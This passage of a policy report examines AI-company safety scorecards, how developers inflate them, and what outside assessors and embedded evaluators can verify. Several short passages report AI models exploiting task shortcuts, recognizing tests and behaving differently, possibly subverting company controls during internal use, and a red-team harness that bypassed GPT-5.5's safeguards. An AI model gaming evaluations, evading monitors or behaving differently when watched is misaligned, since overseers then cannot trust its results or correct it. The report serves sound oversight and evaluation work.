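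The Transparency Index is simpler, with one point for each indicator. Two researchers score each company independently. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 judgments and settled the other 138, about 11 per company, by discussion. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in a total, so 11 disagreements matter much less here than they would if a company had to meet all 100 indicators to reach a level.

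### Latest results and missing answers

The Safety Index uses the US grading scale, on which an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Safety Index, July 2026 | Answered its survey | Transparency Index, December 2025 | Wrote its own report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Yes | 46 | No |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Yes | 35 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind (Google in the Transparency Index) | C (2.01) | Yes | 41 | Yes |
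| Meta | D+ (1.32) | Yes | 31 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | Yes | Not scored | No |
| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | No | 26 | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | No | 14 | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | No | 32 | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | No | 18 | No |

The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places, with an average of 1.83, compared with 0.58 for the four that did not. Companies with good practices may be more willing to describe them. But the survey also gives the experts evidence they would not otherwise see, and answering it is one of the 37 indicators. xAI answered the survey for the previous edition but not for this one, and it fell from fourth place to seventh, although the reviewers also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

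The Transparency Index has a similar gap. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while the six whose reports the researchers compiled averaged 25. Wan and colleagues think the main reason is that companies used their reports to release information that outsiders could not have found. They also looked at six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a change log or terms of use. Companies that wrote their own reports met an average of 4.6 of these, and the others met 3.5. The ratio is 1.3, compared with 2.2 for the whole index, so a general difference in openness probably explains only part of the gap.

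The researchers contacted 23 developers. Seven agreed to write reports, down from 14 the year before. The researchers scored six more because of their importance and gave no score to the other ten, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer. A company that expects a bad score can therefore avoid it by refusing, unless the researchers consider the company too prominent to omit. Researchers could remove that option by scoring every company they contact.

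### Raising a score without better practices

Some developers have earned points for statements that told readers almost nothing. Under the Transparency Index's original criteria, a company could get credit for describing its model's capabilities very broadly. Wan and colleagues give the example of a language model capable of "text generation". In 2025 they tightened the rule, so a company now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have.

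Changes like this make scores hard to compare over time. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but only nine indicators stayed exactly the same, 55 were new, and the set of companies also changed. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* treats the drop as a real loss of openness while noting the change in criteria. Some companies clearly did become more secretive. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and its score fell from 60 to 31.

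Companies can also raise their scores by contesting them. After seeing their initial results, they clarified or corrected an average of 19 indicators each, and their final scores were 9.7 points higher on average. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Many of these changes were surely fair, because the researchers had missed things. But the process favors companies, because they have little reason to contest points they were wrongly given, so the researchers should also recheck a sample of the points they awarded.

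Developers have also tailored their disclosures to the rubric, though this isn't necessarily dishonest. The 2025 reporting template was the first to include an example of a satisfactory answer for each indicator, and nearly all of IBM's answers followed the examples' format. IBM's score rose from 64 to 95, the highest in the index's history. But IBM was also the only company to publish a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce, and it received points for six indicators that no other company met. If the rubric requires useful facts and the answers are true, matching it is what the index is supposed to encourage. The danger is greater when the rubric requires a policy, which takes little effort to write.

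The Future of Life Institute advises each company on how to raise its future score "with relatively modest effort", which for several companies includes publishing a safety framework and a whistleblower policy. A company could do both in a few weeks and change nothing else. The institute partly guards against this by grading a company's reporting culture separately from its written policy. It found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but said that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. If that is right, Meta is a real example of a policy that looks better than the practice, and the institute's researchers found this only because they looked beyond the policy.

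Five of the ten indicators in the Safety Index's information-sharing domain concern whether a company has signed, endorsed, filed or answered something. If the experts weighted indicators equally, these five would make up about a twelfth of the overall grade. One of the five is whether the company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. A company's position on that call need not reflect how well it manages its risks.

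Scores on the NIST-based questionnaire can depend heavily on which documents evaluators read. Dotan and colleagues scored how OpenAI measures its risks using only a 1,200-word web page from April 2023. They gave the company low marks for coverage and robustness because the page mentioned few of the risks in NIST's framework and hardly explained how the company measured them. Duolingo, which had published an 18-page standard for its English test, got a high mark for coverage. In December 2023, OpenAI published a 27-page plan for managing catastrophic risks. The evaluators found it very detailed and thought it pointed to highly robust work on those risks, though not on others such as unfair treatment.

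A company that rates itself could also use the questionnaire's "not applicable" option to drop a weak area. In the earlier example of a developer with four areas at level 4 and protection against theft at level 1, dropping theft protection would raise the average from 3.4 to 4. The evaluator is supposed to give evidence that a statement doesn't apply, but nobody else has to agree.

No one seems to have documented a company inflating its score on this questionnaire. Its design gives companies little reason to, since it is meant to help them improve and no contract depends on it. Dotan and colleagues warn, however, that it carries a risk of "ethics washing" and that evaluators will vary widely in what they accept as evidence. They also suggest that a company that scores well on its policies but badly on identifying, measuring and managing risks may be largely ignoring those policies.

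SaferAI's ratings depend even more on a single document. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explains that a criterion gets 0% if the company's framework does not mention it and 100% if the company carries it out in exemplary fashion. A reviewer working from the framework can see only what the company says it does, so a well-written framework could earn credit for work that nobody does. Still, no company had a high score by July 2025. Anthropic came first with 35%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, Meta with 22%, Google DeepMind with 20% and xAI with 18%. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. The Safety Index also uses SaferAI's criteria to organize its evidence on safety frameworks, so a polished framework could help a company in both assessments.

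### Reports that nobody checks

The Hiroshima framework has no score to inflate, but companies can still make themselves look better than they are. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 24 reports that organizations had submitted by late November 2025, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. A third of the reports relied heavily on links to other pages, in some cases instead of an answer, and a company can change a linked page later without anyone noticing. Several organizations marked multiple questions as not applicable, sometimes for good reason, since not all of them build AI models.

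Most organizations also failed to separate current practices from planned ones. They described safety evaluations and "red teaming", in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, but rarely gave error rates or test results. Some smaller firms mixed useful information with promotion. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questions, many of which cover whether an organization does something but not how.

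The OECD says that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" these reports, and that taking part is neither an endorsement nor a certificate. By November 2026 it had published 60 reports, 25 from the first round and 35 since. The organizations that submitted them range from OpenAI to a Korean preparatory school.

Summaries of the reports can easily omit this caveat. A press release carried by Zawya, *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025), announced that leading developers "are taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure". The analysis drew on the developers' own reports, which the OECD had not verified, so the release presented their claims as an OECD finding, though the claims may well have been true. The Safety Index also counts filing a Hiroshima report as an indicator, so a company can get credit for a document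 that nobody has checked.

A score might make companies take more care, or it might give them more reason to exaggerate. Participants interviewed by University of Tokyo researchers objected to a proposal to rank or score the reports. Their objection is reasonable insofar as a consulting firm and a model developer can't sensibly be compared on the same scale, but companies may also dislike comparisons that expose their gaps. Bogen and colleagues recommend a more modest change, that each report state which parts an outsider audited, who did it, when, and what they found. Readers could then at least separate confirmed practices from claims.

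### Promises kept, unreported or rewritten

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on whether their public disclosures showed that they had kept eight voluntary commitments made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and the average was 54%.

The companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. They scored an average of 17% on this commitment. Wan and colleagues note that 11 of the 16 companies had published nothing about it by the end of 2024.

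The study is better evidence about whether the public can tell if companies keep their promises than about how many they keep. On model weights, the public usually couldn't tell. A company that guarded its weights well but told nobody would score zero, while one that described protections it had never installed could score well. The scores therefore don't show that companies broke nearly half their promises.

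In the 2025 Transparency Index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed measures against theft. Wan and colleagues credit their own index for part of the improvement, because it led some companies to publish new information. The index seems to have changed what companies disclose, although the two sets of companies differ. The indicator requires only a description of the measures, so it doesn't show whether any model became harder to steal.

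Asking a company directly can provide information missing from its public documents. In December 2024, the Brennan Center for Justice (2025) asked Amazon for a statement on its progress toward the White House commitments and an agreement on AI in elections, ahead of a report on all the signatories. Asking for a statement is fair to the company, but a press office's answer still needs supporting evidence.

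A company can also change its promise. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

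Some of the companies have made their pledges depend on what competitors do. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced models, and Google DeepMind's chief executive expressed support for a pause. According to the institute, each would stop only if several well-resourced companies in different countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. The companies have a serious argument for this condition, since one that pauses alone may let a less careful rival take the lead, but customers and regulators who relied on the original pledge have still lost some assurance.

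Rewritten promises are a particular problem for a maturity scale that rates developers on whether they follow their own frameworks. Suppose a developer promises to pause if a model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold. If a model crosses it and the developer changes the promise to "consider appropriate measures" before anyone checks, the developer can claim full compliance. The operator of the scale should therefore keep a dated copy of every commitment, judge each model against the version in force when its tests began, and list withdrawn commitments beside the rating for several years. Developers could still change their commitments for good reasons, but the changes would be public.

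### Whether scorecards reward disclosure or safety

A company can score well on many of these measures by describing its safety work, whether or not that work makes anyone safer. The Transparency Index is not presented as a measure of safety, so IBM's score of 95, more than twice Anthropic's, does not show which company's models are more dangerous. The Safety Index is meant to measure safe conduct more directly, but the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. The Institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the grades do not certify how safely a particular model performs.

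The two indexes also rank companies in a similar order. For the eight companies in both, the rank correlation is 0.79, where 1 would mean the same order. The rankings alone can't show whether more open companies are more careful or the Safety Index is partly measuring openness.

The usual defense of disclosure is that outsiders can check it. If a developer says it completed 12 named tests on a particular model by March 3, a former employee, a rival's researcher or a prosecutor can compare that specific claim with the facts. This makes a false claim easier to detect and to punish under the California and New York laws.

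This is a good argument for specific disclosures, but companies publish few of them, and outsiders can test little of what is published. The 2025 Transparency Index found that 12 of 13 companies published evaluations of what their models could do, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. Four published risk evaluations when they released their models, but outsiders could reproduce only IBM's. Three published evidence on how well their safeguards worked, but outsiders could reproduce none of it.

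Anthropic withheld information on 27 of the 100 indicators, saying it was proprietary. Google argued that publishing its computing figures alongside other technical details could reveal trade secrets and help attackers reconstruct its methods. That may be true of some details, but it is less convincing for safety tests, where a developer could withhold the dangerous questions and still publish the date, the model version, the number of attempts and the pass mark. Wan and colleagues suspect that companies also hold back because disclosing risks could expose them to lawsuits.

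A scoring rule can reduce the penalty for honesty. In the Transparency Index, a developer gets the same point for publishing an alarming test result as for publishing a reassuring one. An expert grading safety may rightly mark the developer down for the alarming result. But if a developer with bad results can get a similar grade by staying silent, it has no reason to publish them. A safety scorecard should therefore grade a missing result at least as harshly as a bad one.

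Scorecards can also use evidence that doesn't depend on what companies say about themselves. The Safety Index includes four sets of benchmark results on how models behave, along with press reports of serious incidents. Developers would find it hard to improve either with a polished policy, although they might train a model to do well on a known benchmark. This evidence also covers only what outsiders can see. The Future of Life Institute can't assess how much companies spend on protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. It looks at how they evaluate the cybersecurity risks of their models, but a developer could do that well and still protect its own weights poorly.

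## What an outside assessor can verify at an AI developer

Suppose an AI developer tells a government buyer that it completes a fixed set of dangerous-capability tests on every model before staff start using that model. Scorecards that rely on public documents can't confirm this. An outside assessor with access inside the company may be able to, depending on what the assessor sees and who chose that material.

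### Seven kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can prove | Access it needs | How a developer could stage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | A rule existed on a certain date | The document and its earlier versions | Write it just before the visit |
| Decision record | Who approved a release, when, and on what information | Release checklists, meeting notes, records of disputes | Fill it in afterwards, or make the real decision elsewhere |
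| Test results | How one model did on one test with one setup | Full transcripts and details of the setup | Report the best of several runs, or test half-heartedly |
| Logs | What ran, when, and for whom | Records from servers and training runs | Leave out a system, or edit the entries |
| Staff interviews | What people say they do, and whether their accounts agree | Private talks with staff the assessor picks | Coach the staff, or pick them |
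| Live demonstration | A control worked once, on the system on display | The live system, ideally with the assessor at the keyboard | Prepare the example in advance |
| Independent re-run | A result holds up when someone else produces it | The model, the test and enough computing power | Hand over a different model from the one in use |

An assessor needs several of these records to check the developer's claim. Suppose the developer's policy dates from January, and the test results and signed release record date from March 3. These documents are consistent, but the server logs show that 40 engineers had been using the model since February 20. To hide this, the developer would have had to alter the logs as well as the paperwork, and 40 people would have known the logs were wrong.

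A half-hearted test for dangerous capabilities can mislead an assessor by making a model look safer. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that results depend heavily on the "harness", the software that gives a model tools, memory and retries. They also depend on how much computing the tester uses. In one UK AI Security Institute test of hacking skills, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that models process) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. A developer that stopped at 10 million could show an assessor genuine results that substantially understated the model's abilities.

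A low success rate can also be misleading. If a model completes an attack in 2% of attempts at $50 each, a success costs $2,500 on average, which many attackers could afford.

Results can also overstate what a model can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take people about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had exploited shortcuts in some of the tasks. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. An assessor needs the transcripts as well as the final score to make such a correction.

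Tests of safeguards also have to match the attacker's skill. A few hundred simple requests can show that a model refuses those, but not that it withstands a more skilled attack. When the UK institute's experts tested GPT-5.5, they used OpenAI's coding agent to build a harness that reused one trick for bypassing the safeguards. According to OpenAI, it worked across the malicious queries the company had supplied.

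An independent re-run avoids many of these problems because the assessor chooses the questions, harness and budget. But the developer still supplies the model, so the assessor has to check that it is the same one the developer has deployed.

Interviews help an assessor find the right records, though they prove little by themselves. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors mainly need access to people. Without it, he told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, even a million documents are useless. An engineer can tell the assessor which documents to read. The assessor should choose whom to interview, perhaps from the list of people who used the model before its release.

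Some safety claims take far more evidence to confirm than to disprove. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors build their work around confirming or disproving a developer's specific safety claims. One claim Apollo is examining at OpenAI is that models have not tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use. A single transcript could disprove this, but confirming it would take logs of all internal use and a reliable way to recognize an attempt.

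### AVERI's four assurance levels

Two assessors can both report that a developer meets a criterion even if one spent three weeks with a model and the other spent a year inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such findings. The proposal comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which its founder, Brundage, describes in *The Launch of AVERI* as a think tank, not an audit firm, though it will run some pilots.

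An assurance level is a rating of the audit, and a maturity level is a rating of the company. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor, so a buyer needs to know both ratings, as in "maturity level 3, confirmed at AAL-1".

| Level | Time | What auditors can examine | What they can still miss | Rough cost | Ready, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
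| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with its filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; hidden systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs; computing and decision records; staff from several departments | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
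| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, and any system, process or decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and inspections at short notice | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

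Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain, and the later dates assumed heavy investment in new methods. They also relied on judgment, rather than measured detection rates, to say what each level can detect. An assessor could measure those rates by planting false records at a cooperative developer and counting how many the auditors found, much as researchers did with payment card scanners.

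Moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 makes the biggest practical difference in detecting inflated self-reports. AAL-1 auditors take a company's statements largely at face value, so they would probably miss the 40 engineers who started early. AAL-2 auditors would reproduce some of the company's tests, compare its release records with staff accounts, and use statistical signatures to check that the model they tested is the one in service. They could catch the early use if the model those engineers used were in their sample, and they are well placed to find sloppiness and selective reporting.

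AAL-2 still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving its auditors. Ruling out such deception requires AAL-3 or AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues considered infeasible when they wrote. They suggest that AAL-4 might one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Until AAL-3 and AAL-4 exist, catching a company determined to lie will depend largely on insiders and penalties.

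They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Cost is a weak objection for those companies because $1 million is a tiny share of their revenue.

An audit can also reach the wrong conclusion about a company even when its findings about each part it examined are correct. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. For example, a developer might protect its public product with login checks and usage limits but keep the model's weights on a poorly guarded research server. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the product's safeguards.

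### What ISO certificates and EU checks cover

ISO/IEC 42001 certification is one of two existing kinds of check that are easy to mistake for an audit like AVERI's. The standard, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews an organization uses to manage its AI. An outside certifier can confirm that an organization has such a system and operates it.

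The certificate doesn't cover how any particular model behaves, and the standard sets no pass mark for dangerous-capability tests. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) classes the standard with guidance that organizations mainly use internally. On a maturity scale, a certificate would be fair evidence that a developer reviews risks and assigns responsibility for them, but no evidence that its tests can find a dangerous model.

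The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market. For most of the high-risk uses that the act lists, including underwriting loans and determining eligibility for benefits, the provider checks its own system under a procedure called internal control. Outside bodies are involved mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. Fortune (2026) is therefore too broad in describing the assessment as an external check on loan and benefits systems, among others.

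Neither route has much of a record yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review (July 2026).

General-purpose models have separate rules and a voluntary code of practice for complying with them. Fortune reports that developers whose models could pose "systemic risks" should give external evaluators free access to test them. In Brundage and colleagues' comparison, the code fully covers misuse, unintended behavior and information security, while the California and New York laws cover the first two only partially. An evaluator who can test the model but not examine the company may learn that the model helps with hacking, but not that a manager overruled staff who had reported this.

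### A maturity matrix for outside assessors

Kim and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, have built a maturity assessment for outsiders to carry out. It has four parts:

- a chart of who should be responsible for what at each stage of an AI system's life
- interview questions for each group, from company leaders to the people the system affects
- a matrix that rates both the process and its results against best practice
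- a template for the report, with recommendations.

Assessors use the interviews to judge the process, and data, models and experiments to judge the results. This lets them notice when a well-run process has produced a poor system, or the reverse.

The researchers tried the framework on a tool that tags business documents at a large private company and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that the framework is comprehensive, works in different organizations and helps assessors find problems specific to each system. The trials also showed that assessors need some flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters.

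These results are promising but weak evidence about how well the framework would resist inflation. The research team ran both trials itself, and neither involved a developer of the most advanced models. Kim and colleagues also present the framework as constructive and potentially voluntary rather than as a punitive audit. As with the SEI's early assessments, people may be less open once a contract depends on the result.

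They also define a third party as anyone outside the team that builds and runs the system, so a colleague from another department could qualify. A scheme that uses the matrix for ratings with consequences should require assessors from outside the organization.

### Outside reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI

Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators of advanced models had no more access than ordinary users. METR was an exception when it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first AAL-1 audits.

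METR then reviewed several developers at once for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one after the companies had approved which non-public details it could disclose. It examined companies rather than individual models, and it designed the review to be repeated regularly instead of being tied to model releases.

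In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to what the companies' own risk teams have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* supports the idea because many risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally, which outsiders can't see by testing a finished product.

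Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had begun to receive "employee-like" access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Two of them have published their terms, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

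| Assessor | People and time | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October 2026 | Employee-like, including internal tools | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | OpenAI can request redactions; Apollo can't freely publish what staff say |
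| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models, selected internal tests, past transcripts and safety documents | OpenAI decides on further access; no published results on internal-only models |

Transluce's pilot is about as short as an AAL-1 audit but includes some of the documents AAL-2 requires. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the program falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Mowshowitz agrees that it falls short of Altman's pledge, but thinks it plausibly satisfies the White House accord in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a deeper assessment in early 2027.

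Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model, but it can't publish the results, so the public will learn nothing about such models from this pilot. That is a large gap. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, often long before release. Transluce's full findings will go to the safety committee of the board of OpenAI's controlling foundation, which can act on them, but buyers and regulators may not see them.

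Under its terms, Apollo can't publish information from employee interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This makes some sense, because one engineer can be wrong, and a good assessor would look for a second source anyway. But it also lets OpenAI keep an embarrassing statement out of the report when no record supports it. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limited its conclusions, as Mowshowitz notes.

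The program's other two assessments differ in purpose. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in depth, looking for misbehavior that the company's own monitors missed. Because the study covers only one training run, it can't support a rating of the whole company. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to a private diagnosis.

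### What developers ask of assessors

OpenAI wants outside evaluators to state exactly what claim a test supports, which system they tested, how much they spent, and how they checked for errors such as unsolvable tasks and answers the model had already seen in training. This is reasonable, since a badly run outside test can mislead buyers as much as a badly run internal one. The same rules would be a good standard for the results developers report about themselves.

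The playbook distinguishes an evaluation, which is a single test, from an assessment, which may also draw on documents and interviews. Nearly all its advice concerns evaluations, so it helps an assessor judge a test result but not whether managers respected that result when they released the model.

Frontier Model Forum (2025), a report from an industry body of leading AI developers, states that outside assessments complement internal safety processes but do not replace them. This is true of an assessor who visits for six weeks, but the internal processes still need to be checked.

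OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). Publishing an unfixed flaw that criminals could exploit would be irresponsible, but a maturity report written after the repairs could hide how the company was operating before the assessor came. The report should give the maturity level the assessor first found and, separately, the level after repairs.

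### Secrecy and control over access

Developers object that some evidence is too sensitive to share. Anthropic says malicious actors could use some of its safety information, and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. It offers deep access to a few evaluators, who then publish their evidence and conclusions. This answers the objection to giving assessors access, but the company still has some control over what becomes public.

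Companies in other industries already share secrets with outsiders during audits and mergers. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar safeguards for AI, such as company-owned laptops, on-site work, and separate teams that each see only part of the sensitive material. Assessors who leaked anything could face professional sanctions and contractual liability.

An assessor can sometimes test a model without either side revealing confidential material to the other. In an August 2026 pilot, AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't read. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that both sides first approved the code. The test questions and the model's weights then entered the enclave encrypted, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Google therefore couldn't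 prepare the model for the questions, and AVERI couldn't copy the weights.

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers working on related methods. For model tests, these methods are a good reply to the secrecy objection, but they won't reveal who approved a release or whether staff felt able to object.

Redactions are harder to settle. Amodei said Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding simply because it was unfavorable. Chiodo told Krywko that reserving such a right from the start means "you've already lost the game". The legal scholar Lilian Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial rather than technical. Their worry is justified if the company alone decides what counts as proprietary. A maturity scheme can reduce the problem by letting companies redact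 evidence but not verdicts. For example, a company should not be able to remove the statement "The developer did not complete the required tests on two of its five models", because it gives nothing useful to an attacker, but the details could stay confidential.

The developer also controls what an assessor sees. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Such a list from Microsoft's assessors would have helped FedRAMP's reviewers. Brundage and colleagues go further, proposing that auditors draw an unfavorable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. That rule discourages companies from withholding evidence, as long as someone independent can decide what counts as a good reason.

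More than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling for full editorial control, several evaluators at each company, and openness about the terms. Transluce's pilot meets the openness condition well, but it doesn't fully meet the editorial control condition because of the redaction rights and the ban on publishing results about internal-only models.

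### Changing systems and scarce assessors

A finding about an AI system can go out of date within days. The developer may give a model a new tool or loosen a filter, and the product will behave differently under the same name. Suppose that changes big enough to matter arrive at random, six times a year on average. The chance that none has occurred t years after an assessment is

e^(−6t)

which is 22% after three months and 5% after six.

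Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check each thing as often as it tends to change. They would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review each major release or incident as it happens, and monitor the live product automatically. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and would lapse or drop a level when one of them changed. There is no agreement yet on how big a change should trigger this. GovAI recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

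Models may also recognize a test and behave differently during it, which makes good behavior in tests weaker evidence about ordinary use.

Verification takes people with rare skills. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because auditors can't judge work that none of them understands. Few organizations could assemble such a team, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists in areas such as biological weapons or network security and take responsibility for the whole report.

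The shortage also makes independence harder to protect. Many of the people who understand these systems own shares in the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit, but would let specialists take part if they disclose theirs. In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. With so few leading developers, an AI audit firm may struggle to stay under that limit.

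METR is already reviewing both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its earlier report covered several developers. This lets METR compare companies, but any blind spot in its methods would affect all of those reviews. Each Transluce employee who works on OpenAI's premises needs OpenAI's approval. Screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest is sensible, but publishing the number of people OpenAI rejects would make this power harder to misuse.

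Assessors who spend a long time inside a company risk losing their independence. Chiodo warns that auditors with a desk, a badge and an invitation to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticize people who have become almost friends. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But short visits leave assessors dependent on what the company chooses to show them. One compromise would be to have a team on site gather evidence and colleagues who have never worked on site decide the rating.
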